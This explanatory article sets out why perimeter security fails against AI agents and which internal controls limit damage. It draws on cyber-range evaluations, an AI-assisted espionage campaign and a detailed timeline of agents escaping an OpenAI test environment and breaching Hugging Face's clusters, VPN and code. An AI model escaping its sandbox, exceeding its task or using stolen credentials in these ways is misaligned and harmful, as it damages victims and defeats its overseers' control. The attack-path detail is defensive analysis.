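# AI agents inside a network: why perimeter security falls short and which internal controls limit the damage

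## What perimeter security protects and what it takes for granted

Perimeter security defends a computer network at its boundary with the internet. An organisation puts its strongest controls on that boundary and largely trusts the machines and people behind it. An intruder who gets past the boundary therefore faces much less resistance. This weakness is old and well known, but AI agents make it more serious. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by running tools and reading the results. An agent operating inside the perimeter is an automated insider, regardless of who sent it or why.

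### A small company's network

Take a company with sixty employees and one office. It has laptops, a file server, a payroll database, a login server that checks passwords, a backup server, and a public web server. An AI agent answers routine customer email.

Each server runs one or more services, which are programs that wait for other machines to connect. Every machine has a network address, and a port number identifies which of its services a connection is for, like a flat number in a large building.

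A firewall between the office and the internet checks each attempted connection against rules about its source, destination and port. Under this company's rules, which are typical, staff can connect out to almost anything, but connections from the internet can reach only the website and the VPN. *A Network Firewall* (Ranum, 1992) described the purpose of a firewall as keeping "miscreants and unwelcome visitors" away from the machines on a private network, and that purpose has hardly changed.

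The same device usually performs address translation. Machines in the office have private addresses that don't work on the internet. When a laptop requests a web page, the device replaces the laptop's address with the company's single public one and records the change so that the reply reaches the right laptop. An incoming connection that no internal machine requested matches no record, so the device drops it. Engineers introduced translation mainly because public addresses were scarce, and hiding the internal machines was a side effect.

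Employees at home connect through a VPN (virtual private network), an encrypted tunnel from their laptop to the office network. Traditionally, a laptop connected this way can reach whatever it could reach from a desk in the building.

All of this governs which machines can connect. Accounts and their permissions determine what happens after that. To use an account, a person or program presents a credential, which is anything that proves identity to a system, such as a password, key, token or certificate. Accounts used by programs instead of people are called machine identities. The nightly backup job uses one to log in to every server. Its credential is stored on the backup server, and a copy would work as well as the original.

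The firewall at the edge doesn't filter traffic between internal systems. When the payroll clerk's laptop queries the payroll database, for example, the connection never passes through the firewall. If the clerk opens a malicious attachment, the laptop becomes a foothold, the first machine, account or process inside the network that an intruder controls. The malicious program connects outward, which the rules allow, and receives its instructions in the replies. The intruder can then use the laptop to reach every internal service it can connect to, and the edge firewall won't filter those connections. Moving from one internal system to another after gaining a foothold is called lateral movement.

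### Three assumptions

Relying on perimeter security means assuming that anything inside the network deserves trust, that internal services are safe because outsiders cannot see them, and that an intruder works slowly enough for someone to notice.

Trusting everything inside the network began as a sensible way to save effort. *The Design of a Secure Internet Gateway* (Cheswick, 1990) describes the machines that stood between AT&T's internal network and the internet. A sweep of 1,300 computers inside Bell Labs had found more than 300 with at least one known security hole, as researchers would install an operating system and forget about it. It was feasible to guard one gateway but not to keep every workstation secure. The Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the internet's technical design, took a similar view at a 1994 workshop. Its report, quoted in *The de-perimeterisation of information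 security* (Spencer and Pizio, 2023), treats firewalls as a reaction to the administrative problem of "configuring a large number of host systems for good security". Two Google employees, Ward and Beyer (2014), conceded in *BeyondCorp* that the arrangement worked well enough for a company whose staff all worked in its own buildings.

Perimeter security has never protected against people with legitimate access. *No More Chewy Centers* (Kindervag, 2010) describes the case of Philip Cummings, who worked on the help desk of a firm that supplied software to the three big American credit bureaus. His job gave him access to clients' passwords and subscription codes. A crime ring offered $60 for each credit report, and Cummings set up a laptop to download them automatically. Because the credentials were real, a firewall had no basis for blocking the downloads. The thefts continued until 2002, two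 years after Cummings had left the job, and covered about 30,000 identities. The bureaus never noticed the thefts, which were discovered by a customer, Ford Motor Credit, partly from its bills.

Hiding a service protects it only if there is no other way in. A stranger who cannot connect to the payroll database cannot guess its passwords or exploit its bugs, however old the software is. In November 1988, Bell Labs was lucky to escape the Internet Worm, a self-copying program that spread across the internet. AT&T's gateway resisted the worm, but the company also had a second, unguarded link to the outside. By Cheswick's account, the worm failed to cross it only because few machines at the far end had a record of the link and those machines went down first.

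Larger companies later lost track of their own perimeters. Paul Simmonds, a former security chief at AstraZeneca, told Spencer and Pizio that in the 1990s the drug company had 137,000 active addresses inside its perimeter and about 2,500 undocumented firewall rules. Even a perfect perimeter does not hide anything from someone who already controls a laptop inside it. Participants in the 1994 workshop also recorded the worry that firewalls "foster a false sense of security", leading administrators to neglect the systems behind them.

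The assumption that intruders move slowly was the most natural of the three, since intruders were people who had to look around, work out what each system was for, try things, and sleep. Kindervag called the breaches of the time "low and slow", with thieves collecting data for weeks, months or years. This gave defenders time, though they often failed to use it. The security firm Mandiant reported in *M-Trends 2026* that intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days in the cases it investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, and for North Korean IT workers who had got themselves hired, the median was 122 days. Mandiant (2026) attributed the longer stays partly to intruders who settle on devices at the network's edge, which often lack standard monitoring, and noted that other groups prioritize speed. Help Net Security (2026) covered the findings under the headline "Attackers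 are handing off access in 22 seconds", which refers to the group that breaks in passing access to the group that exploits it.

### From the crunchy shell to zero trust

Cheswick knew the gateway's limits. He wrote that the old design made the network "a sort of crunchy shell around a soft, chewy center", because nothing had ever tested the machines inside. The replacement gateway held no secrets, in case somebody defeated it in a way nobody had foreseen, and Bell Labs continued to scan its internal machines for holes. Cheswick also warned that insiders could bring in infected programs. Spencer and Pizio are right that the perimeter's early advocates were less naive than later critics claimed. Perimeter security spread through industry, but often without the internal scanning that Bell Labs had used alongside it.

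The Jericho Forum, a group that security chiefs at large corporations set up in 2003, led an organised attack on reliance on perimeter security. In the forum's *Visioning White Paper*, Bleech (2005) described existing security as a series of concentric walls, which assumed that an organisation owns and controls the infrastructure it uses. Outsourcing, shared networks and business partners with access to internal systems were making that assumption false. The forum's *Commandments* of 2007 kept a role for boundary firewalls in "basic network protection" but called for individual systems and data to be capable of protecting themselves, and for every device to maintain its security policy on an untrusted network. When the forum closed in 2013, Dobson and Hietala (2013) announced that it had accomplished its mission and that the disappearance of the perimeter was an established fact. A year later,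 however, Ward and Beyer (2014) wrote that virtually every company still used firewalls to enforce perimeter security.

Kindervag, then an analyst at the research firm Forrester, named the alternative "zero trust", a design in which being inside the network does not grant access and the system checks every request. Almost every firewall at the time had one socket labelled "trusted" and another labelled "untrusted", and Kindervag proposed treating both as untrusted. He also called for secure access to every resource wherever the request came from, inspection and logging of internal as well as external traffic, and least privilege, which means giving each account only the permissions its job needs, for only as long as it needs them.

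Google showed what this looks like in a working company. The BeyondCorp website's *A New Approach to Enterprise Security* traces the project to Operation Aurora, an attack in 2009. Ward and Beyer walk through the case of an engineer opening an internal application for reviewing code, and the steps are the same in the office and in a coffee shop:

1. The laptop presents a certificate that identifies it as a device the company manages.
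2. A gateway in front of the application sends the engineer to a login page, which asks for two proofs of identity and issues a short-lived token.
3. An access engine checks that the engineer belongs to the right group, that the device is in good standing, and that both have a high enough trust level. A laptop that has missed a recent security update may drop a level.
4. If every check passes, the request goes through to the application. The engine repeats the checks on each new request.

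The office network itself gives a laptop little more than a connection to the internet.

The standard reference, *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares the older perimeter model to an airport, where passengers pass one checkpoint and everyone in the boarding area then counts as trusted. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to each resource, which shrinks the trusted area behind it. One component decides on each request, and another opens or closes the connection. The decision is based on the account, the state of the device, recent behaviour and circumstances such as the time of day. Permission to use one resource does not carry over to the next, and the organisation has to keep monitoring its devices and traffic and revising its rules based on what it finds.

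Zero trust assumes that an intruder is already inside the network, and it does not promise to keep intruders out. Rose and colleagues give the example of an attacker with a human resources employee's credentials and laptop, who may still be able to open the employee database because the account is meant to have that access. They also write that zero trust "prevents" compromised accounts from moving laterally, but this is true only where permissions are narrow. The small company's backup account can log in to every server, so anyone who holds its credential can do the same, and each login will be authorised.

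Zero trust also creates new targets. An attacker who takes over the component that approves requests can approve their own, and one who copies the access rules can see which accounts are worth stealing. Few organisations adopt zero trust completely. Rose and colleagues expected most to run a mixture of zero trust and perimeter defences, and Google, with far more engineers than most, anticipated a long tail of older applications that would be hard to move. NIST has since worked with 24 collaborators to build 19 zero trust systems out of commercial products. This is good evidence that an organisation can buy and assemble the parts, but it doesn't show how well the result resists an intruder.

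### How an AI agent comes to be inside

Sometimes an attacker runs the agent. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) of Unit 42, the threat research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, tracked campaigns in which attackers used autonomous agents and standard tools to automate intrusions across several platforms. Unit 42 also described an intruder whose agents helped breach an enterprise network in under ten hours, work that would normally take weeks (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours*). At an internet provider, an intruder compromised three neighbouring servers within 13 minutes, in an attack that Microsoft linked to a tool called CyberStrikeAI (The Hacker News, 2026, *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers*).

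Even ten hours is very short compared with the median of 14 days to detection. But these are single cases that security companies chose to publish, probably among the more striking ones, so they do not establish a typical speed. Like a human intruder, an attacker's agent needs a foothold and has to find or steal each credential it uses.

An attacker can skip much of that work by hijacking an agent that the organisation deployed itself. The small company's email agent reads messages from strangers, and one of those messages may contain text that the agent treats as an instruction, a technique known as prompt injection. The agent already has an account, permission to look up customer records and a place on the internal network. In 2020, Rose and colleagues warned of this problem in software that administers security systems. An attacker might trick such an agent into a task that the attacker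 has no permission to perform, or steal the agent's credentials and impersonate it. They also noted that software may need less proof of identity than people do to log in, such as a single key where an employee would need a second proof.

An agent can also go beyond its task with no attacker involved. *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* (Schuett, 2026) draws this lesson from OpenAI's accidental intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and points out that agents can improvise while using legitimate credentials. Defenders can classify the same agent differently, since the agent that exceeded its task at OpenAI was an outside intruder to Hugging Face.

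An organisation decides in advance which account its own agent uses, what that account may do and which systems the agent can connect to, and it can switch the agent off. It has none of these options with an attacker's agent. The perimeter adds almost nothing to these controls, because the email agent has been behind the firewall with a working credential since the company installed it.

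## Deciding what an automated intruder can do

A threat model is a written account of who might attack an organisation, what they want, where they would start and what they are capable of. If the sixty-person company has one, it probably describes a human attacker, and the company chose its internal controls with that attacker in mind. The capability part now also needs to cover how far an AI agent could get from one foothold, how fast, and at what cost. Most of the evidence on this comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attackers or defenders. The rest comes from real intrusions and is much less detailed.

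### The Zero Energy test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. Its hardest range to date, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI did not plant a weak route for the models to find, as it had in earlier ranges.

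The technical report describes a network much better defended than the small company's. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the network had three separate Active Directory forests, for corporate, management and research systems. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and logins, and a forest is a self-contained installation of it, so an administrator of one forest doesn't automatically have power in another. Staff logged in through a single sign-on service, and administrators had a dedicated workstation for privileged work. The network signed or encrypted its internal traffic, and its machines ran endpoint protection, software that looks for malicious activity on them and blocks it.

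Each agent started on a machine connected to this network, with no account on it. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research forest, and it had to obtain a stored form of the chief administrator's password as proof. AISI gave the agents only this objective. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models achieved it in every completed run and a third never did.

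| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Many headlines cited the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, but the medians are a better basis for planning. Some coverage also compared the five hours with the five months spent building the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it, not human attackers with AI ones.

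The agent succeeded in all twelve attempts, but twelve is a small sample. An agent with a success rate of only 78% would still succeed twelve times out of twelve about once in twenty such trials. It is fair to conclude that the agent nearly always succeeds, but not that it always does, though the difference hardly matters to a defender.

How the agents got in matters more. They formed hypotheses about the services they had trouble breaking into, designed experiments, combined what they learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before. So a threat model that assumes an agent can only apply published techniques to published weaknesses is out of date, at least for the strongest models.

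### What Zero Energy leaves open

AISI tested the models without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, which are meant to block or limit help with hacking. OpenAI told *The Guardian* that it released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for anyone wanting broader access. The results therefore describe what the model can do without these safeguards, and an ordinary customer would get less help with hacking from it.

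The test also had no security team. Endpoint protection ran automatically, but no person or AI system responded to incidents, so an agent that triggered an alarm in hour two could carry on until hour fifteen. The test therefore doesn't show whether an agent could avoid detection or keep its access while people tried to remove it.

Several technical conditions also favoured the agents. AISI turned off a group of Windows protections because they did not work well on the range's virtual machines. These protections include Credential Guard, which isolates stored credentials from the rest of the operating system, so their absence is a significant gap in a test about taking over accounts. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The agents' goal was narrow, since an intruder who wants to steal a research archive or halt production has more to do after becoming an administrator.

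Other test conditions could help or hinder an intruder. The range was smaller than most corporate networks, so an agent had less to search, but there were no careless employees or forgotten old systems to exploit. The range was also entirely on-premises, with no cloud login service, and the agent had no internet access. AISI thinks that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could all have improved the results, which it calls "a floor, not a ceiling".

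The last flaw was accidental. AISI had meant the agents to break in through the servers that faced the outside, but a misconfigured router treated connections from their starting machine as internal. The agents could therefore skip this stage and reach protected internal services and login servers from the beginning. AISI describes their position as one of assumed compromise, as if an attacker already had a foothold.

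This makes Zero Energy poor evidence about perimeters, since no run shows whether the agents would have got past the outer servers or how long they would have needed. It is better evidence about what follows a break-in, because the agents spent all 15.4 hours of the median run on the problem a company faces once somebody has opened a malicious attachment. The agents held no credentials, while an intruder on a payroll clerk's laptop usually gets the clerk's account, files and saved passwords. However, the agents could reach more systems than a laptop on a well-segmented network could, because the router error opened services that AISI had meant to protect. The result is therefore weak evidence about segmentation. The next version of the range will test an outside start and an inside start separately.

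A second evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by the AI security company Irregular, reported a sharp rise in capability over GPT-5.6 Sol but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This is compatible with the Zero Energy findings, because Irregular used its own targets and Zero Energy lacked Credential Guard and the latest updates. A defender can conclude that good standard practice didn't stop these models, but not that nothing can.

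### From two steps to a whole network

GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt, came out in July 2026. Both models that succeeded were available for testing by November. Defenders need to know whether that jump was a one-off, and an older AISI range provides a longer record.

The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended corporate network of about twenty machines across four subnets (address ranges). The agent starts with access to the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack, but its earlier paper on the simulation put the figure at 14, so these estimates of human effort are approximate.

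That paper, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compared seven models released over eighteen months. It measured each agent's effort in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed an average of 9.8. The best single run reached step 22.

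Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million also improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and required no extra skill from the operator. Performance rose with the logarithm of the budget, so each tenfold increase produced a roughly equal improvement. A 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 cost only about $85.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole range. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The later Mythos version was also the first model to complete a second range, an attack on a simulated industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI notes that it saw this improvement without a new model release, so a threat model that lists dangerous models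 by name can go out of date without anyone noticing.

AISI also estimates the length of the tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly a sixfold increase in a year, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than that trend. The exact rate is uncertain because the longest tasks are few and the human timings are incomplete, but the length is clearly increasing.

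### When the safeguards stop mattering

The safeguards on a commercial model protect a defender only while attackers lack an equally good model without safeguards. Anybody can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Its developer cannot monitor how people use it, ban a user or take it back, and users can often remove its training to refuse harmful requests.

In mid-2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On short, self-contained tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5, which gives the upper figure of seven months. AISI considers this second comparison weaker because it uses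 only a few ranges.

The open models were also cheaper. A 100-million-token run on The Last Ones cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If the same lag applied, an open-weight model of similar ability would appear between mid-March and mid-June 2027. These dates are for planning and are not a forecast. AISI warned that it could not tell from its measurements whether open models would repeat even the jump made by Mythos Preview. Still, a company that takes a year to reorganise its network should plan for attackers having a model this capable without the safeguards.

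### What agents have done in real intrusions

Attackers used AI agents in real intrusions before any model could complete a range. Anthropic's November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, describes a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A small number of the intrusions succeeded.

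People chose the targets, built the system that directed the agents, and told Claude it was running defensive tests for a legitimate security firm. After that, they mostly decided whether to move from scouting to breaking in, whether to use stolen credentials to go deeper, and what data to take. Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six such decisions in each campaign and that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work.

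Claude mapped the targets' systems and looked for weaknesses. Inside a network, it collected credentials and worked out which internal services each one gave access to. It then sorted the stolen data by likely intelligence value and wrote up the results. At the peak of the attack, it made thousands of requests, often several per second.

Claude also made mistakes that a human intruder would be unlikely to make. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries. The operators had to check its claims, which Anthropic regarded as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

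The account is imperfect evidence because it comes from the company whose product the attackers used, and the company did not name the victims. A percentage of "the work" is also ambiguous, because choosing the target may take a minute and matter more than a day of scanning. But the campaign took place more than six months before any model completed The Last Ones. An agent that would have failed that test was good enough for espionage because people supplied the judgement it lacked. A model's failure on a range therefore doesn't show that attackers can't use it.

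More recent evidence suggests that the practice has spread. In November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, affecting organisations in several sectors (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The attackers mostly combined freely available hacking software with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC added that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that the agents' tools offered nothing a typical attacker would lack.

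A threat model should cover both mediocre agents that try old weaknesses quickly and stronger agents capable of original research like that described in Zero Energy. The company is much more likely to meet a mediocre agent, but the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face showed that the stronger kind also operates outside test ranges.

### How an agent differs from a human intruder

In its annual review for 2026, the NCSC expects attackers to want the same things as before. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), it judges that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. The company can therefore keep the motives in its threat model and revise the methods.

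Speed is the most obvious difference, though people easily exaggerate it. An agent can issue several requests a second, but the best model still took a median of 15 hours on a difficult network because it had to read, plan and recover from errors, as a human intruder would. It worked without stopping, so a run of that length that began at six on a Friday evening would finish on Saturday morning, before anyone at the small company had looked at a screen.

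An attacker can also run many agents at once. A criminal group has a limited number of skilled people and must choose which victims are worth their time, which has given small companies some protection. With agents, the group only has to pay for more computing to attack more targets. It can send one copy to each of thirty victims, or one to each server in a single network.

Some internal defences depend on an intruder getting bored. If a password is in one of 40,000 old documents on the file server, a person may give up looking after an hour, but an agent can read them all. Persistence isn't always enough, though. GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 of The Last Ones, and *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of open test networks, found in June that leading systems still missed hidden weaknesses and struggled with long chains of actions after breaking in.

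Copies of an agent can share what they find almost immediately. If one copy finds that the backup account's credential opens the payroll database, it can record this in a shared file, and every other copy can then use the credential. Human teams share discoveries too, but someone has to write up or explain each one, and colleagues have to learn the technique. An operator can also save a method that worked against one victim and give it to agents attacking the next. Mistakes spread the same way, so if one copy wrongly reports that a password works, twenty copies may try it and fail.

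### The arithmetic of cheap failure

An agent's operator loses only a few tokens when an attempt fails, so the agent can try weaknesses that a human intruder might skip to save time and avoid getting caught.

Suppose that each attempt has a probability *p* of success and that the attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no effect on the next. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Take a *p* of 0.1%, or one in a thousand:

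- With 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or 4.9%.
- With 5,000 attempts, it is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%.

An agent that can make 5,000 attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once, while a person who could manage only 50 would probably look for a better method. An attempt here means a small action, such as trying a credential on one more service, rather than a complete run. Five thousand complete runs at Zero Energy's median price would cost $840,000.

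Retries also help an agent through a long chain of steps. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at 94% of individual network-attack tasks. At that rate, an intrusion requiring twenty such steps in a row would succeed only 29% of the time without retries, but 93% of the time with one independent retry at each step. Real steps vary in difficulty, but this calculation helps explain how a modest gain in reliability or error recovery can turn an agent that rarely finishes into one that usually does.

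Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be badly wrong in either direction. The 0.1% might be an average over many networks. Suppose one network in a thousand has a particular flaw, and any attempt to exploit it there succeeds. A single attempt on a randomly chosen network then has a 0.1% chance of success, and making 5,000 attempts on the same network doesn't raise that chance, because the other 999 networks don't have the flaw. Similarly, if an account has no permission to read the payroll database, all 5,000 requests from it will fail.

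Copies of the same model also tend to fail in the same way. In *Autonomous Adversary*, Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) had agents start from a foothold in a test network and try to move between machines. The agents often failed, even when an expert had written their plan, and they repeatedly mishandled credentials. GPT-5.6 Sol's record on Zero Energy fits this pattern, since repeated attempts did not make up for whatever it lacked. AISI thought more time, more tokens or different instructions might have helped, but these would change the attempt rather than repeat it. *AgentCyberRange*, however, found that results varied widely between runs, and retrying is more useful when they do.

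Learning from failed attempts raises an automated intruder's odds of success. The agents in Zero Energy used each failure to design the next experiment, so their hundredth attempt was better than their first.

The defender can lower an intruder's odds of success. Researchers can reset a test range between runs, but a real network keeps a record of earlier attempts. A login server may lock an account after ten wrong passwords, and an administrator who notices the failures may disconnect the laptop. Each failure gives the defender a chance to detect the agent, even if the agent loses little by failing. How much detection helps depends on whether anyone responds in time, which Zero Energy did not test.

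### An entry for the small company

The NCSC responded to Zero Energy by saying that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". For the company with sixty employees, the capability part of a threat model dated December 2026 could consist of these assumptions:

1. The intruder controls one employee's laptop and the account logged in on it. This is a more realistic start than Zero Energy's, where the agents had no account.
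2. It will find every service that the laptop can connect to and try every known weakness in them. It may also find a weakness that nobody has published, so the obscurity of the payroll software counts for nothing.
3. It needs one night. Agents took a median of 15 hours on a much better defended network.
4. An intrusion costs under $200 in computing, so the company is not too small to be worth attacking.
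5. It will make mistakes, such as trying credentials that don't work. The company treats these as opportunities for detection and does not rely on them to stop the intruder.
6. It cannot use a permission that no account within its reach holds, or connect to a system that it has no route to, unless it finds a flaw in whatever enforces the restriction.

The email agent needs its own entry, because anyone who hijacks it can act only through the tools the company gave it. If it can read messages and look up customer records but cannot run programs or open other connections, it cannot scan the network, however capable its model is.

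The entry's lines on how often an agent would get in from outside and how well it would do against a team actively defending the network should stay marked as unknown. The entry also needs an expiry date. Capability is doubling in under five months and open models are perhaps four months behind, so an annual review is too slow, and three or four a year would be more sensible.

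## Tracing one foothold to administrator access: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

A detailed record of a real intrusion is a good way to check a threat model's assumptions, and the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face is unusually well documented. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, three days after the intrusion ended, and a much longer reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. OpenAI, whose models broke in, published its own technical report in August.

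A defender reviews an intrusion step by step, asking what trust each step relied on and which control would have blocked it. Trust here means anything that lets a request succeed, such as a permission, an open connection or an accepted credential. Suppose an intruder on the payroll clerk's laptop copies the small company's customer contracts from the file server. That step relied on the clerk's permission to read every folder, and limiting that permission to the payroll folder would have blocked it.

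A control belongs in the answer only if it would have blocked an intruder who had already completed all the earlier steps. Antivirus software on the laptop doesn't qualify in this example because it has already failed. Alerts may be useful, but they don't qualify either because they don't block anything.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. Agents in the test escaped a supposedly isolated environment through a shared service that could reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test and searched for it using credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online.

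### From a dataset preview to the source code

Hugging Face's customers upload datasets, and its website shows a preview of the first rows. To make the preview, a program called a worker opens the uploaded file on the company's production systems, which serve real users. A perimeter gives little protection here because accepting files from strangers is part of the company's business. The same is true of the small company's email agent, which has to accept messages from strangers.

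The workers run in containers, which keep a program separate from others on the same machine. A machine that runs containers is called a node, and a group of nodes managed together is a cluster. Hugging Face manages its clusters with Kubernetes, widely used software that decides where each container runs and stores the credentials, called secrets, that containers need. A program in a container shouldn't be able to control its node, and a node should have little power over the rest of the cluster.

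At 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, a worker opened a dataset that an agent had prepared and returned the contents of some of its local files, including credentials for production systems. The agent couldn't yet run commands on the worker, but 26 minutes later the credentials were on a message board that the agents shared. At 16:07 an agent used a second weakness in the same software to run a command on a worker, which gave the agents a foothold.

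The agents spent the evening widening their access. A program in a container could obtain the node's credentials, and the cluster accepted these and issued new tokens for other accounts. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a detailed summary of Hugging Face's reconstruction, reports that at 19:53 an agent started a container with access to a node's entire disk, which gave it root, or full control, on that node. The agents also searched the cluster's secrets, where they found a key to the company's code repositories at 19:32 and one to its VPN at 20:18.

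Later that night, an agent made the biggest single gain by using a compromised worker's account to read a connector's credential. Hugging Face's tool for managing access to its clusters uses this connector, a piece of software with its own machine identity. Several clusters accepted the credential, and somebody had mistakenly put the connector's account in the administrators' group. The agents used the credential to list about 54 destinations, and early the next morning they started a container with control of its host machine in another cluster.

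The code repositories were accessible only to machines on the VPN. Late on 12 July an agent used the stolen key to enrol an outside machine in the VPN. According to noze, the agent reached 181 devices from that machine. The agents downloaded four private repositories. On 13 July they changed the code in one and opened a draft pull request, a proposal to merge a change into the main version. Opening it set off the repository's automatic jobs.

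| Step | Trust used | Missing control |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded dataset to production credentials | The worker followed references in a stranger's file while holding production credentials | An isolated place to make previews, with no production credentials in it |
| Uploaded dataset to commands on a worker | The worker could run settings in the file as code | Software that reads settings only as data |
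| Container to node | Containers could get the node's credentials and open its disk | A block on both |
| Worker to secrets | Accounts could read credentials for unrelated systems | Permission to read only the secrets needed for the job |
| One cluster to several | Several clusters accepted one connector credential with administrator rights | A separate, limited credential for each cluster |
| Outside machine to VPN | The VPN accepted a key as sufficient proof | A check that the company manages the machine |
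| VPN to source code | The repositories accepted a stolen key that could write as well as read | Keys limited to particular repositories, and to reading where possible |

Hugging Face's repairs support some of the entries in the last column. The company closed both weaknesses in the dataset software, stopped containers from reaching the service that issues node credentials, and tightened the rules on which containers its clusters will start. The other entries are inferences from the trust relationships that the agents used.

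The path branched, although the table shows it as a single line. The agents found the VPN and repository keys hours before they used the connector. Fixing only the connector's account might have kept them out of Hugging Face's other clusters, but probably not out of its source code. Stricter limits on which secrets a worker could read would have hindered both branches. So a defender should look for the earliest step that several later ones depend on, even if a later step did more damage.

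The connector is much like the small company's backup account. In both cases, one program needed to reach many systems, and whoever set up its account gave it a single credential for all of them. The resulting trust is easy to overlook because it causes no problems in normal use.

### Checking the figures

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, according to its summary, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces. This is the number most often cited for the intrusion. The daily counts in noze's account add up to 17,613, but 4,914 of these actions (28%) date from 9 and 10 July, before any Hugging Face worker had disclosed a credential. They include the escape from OpenAI's environment and the agents' preparations elsewhere. At most 12,699 actions therefore belong to the intrusion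 itself. On the busiest day, 11 July, the agents took 7,677 actions, an average of one every 11 seconds.

Most of the actions failed, as Hugging Face acknowledged in comments quoted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Neither company gives an exact failure rate. The total is a minimum, because Hugging Face worked from logs it retrieved from one outside machine the agents had used as a base. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an independent investigation, recovered more than 80,000 pieces of the agents' attack code from public traces. One action can involve many pieces of code or none, so the two totals aren't comparable.

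OpenAI reports that its agents ran code on 41 workers. noze mentions eleven nodes under the agents' control. These counts are compatible because one node can run several workers. The agents listed the 54 destinations that the access tool offered to connect to, but they did not necessarily enter them, and nobody has reported that they took over all 54.

OpenAI's figure of "under 13 hours" covers the time from the first command on a worker, at 16:07 on 11 July, to administrative and host-level access in several clusters early the next morning. It leaves out the previous eleven and a half hours, when the agents held stolen production credentials but couldn't yet run commands. Counting from the first disclosed credential, they needed about a day, all within one weekend.

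The best source for the number of agents is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three researchers, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days working at OpenAI's offices and found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI's own report gives no total, but the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) says the company confirmed the figure of 700. The newspaper says the attack lasted six days, which is about how long the agents used the message board. Wijk and colleagues date the start of the attack itself to 11 July.

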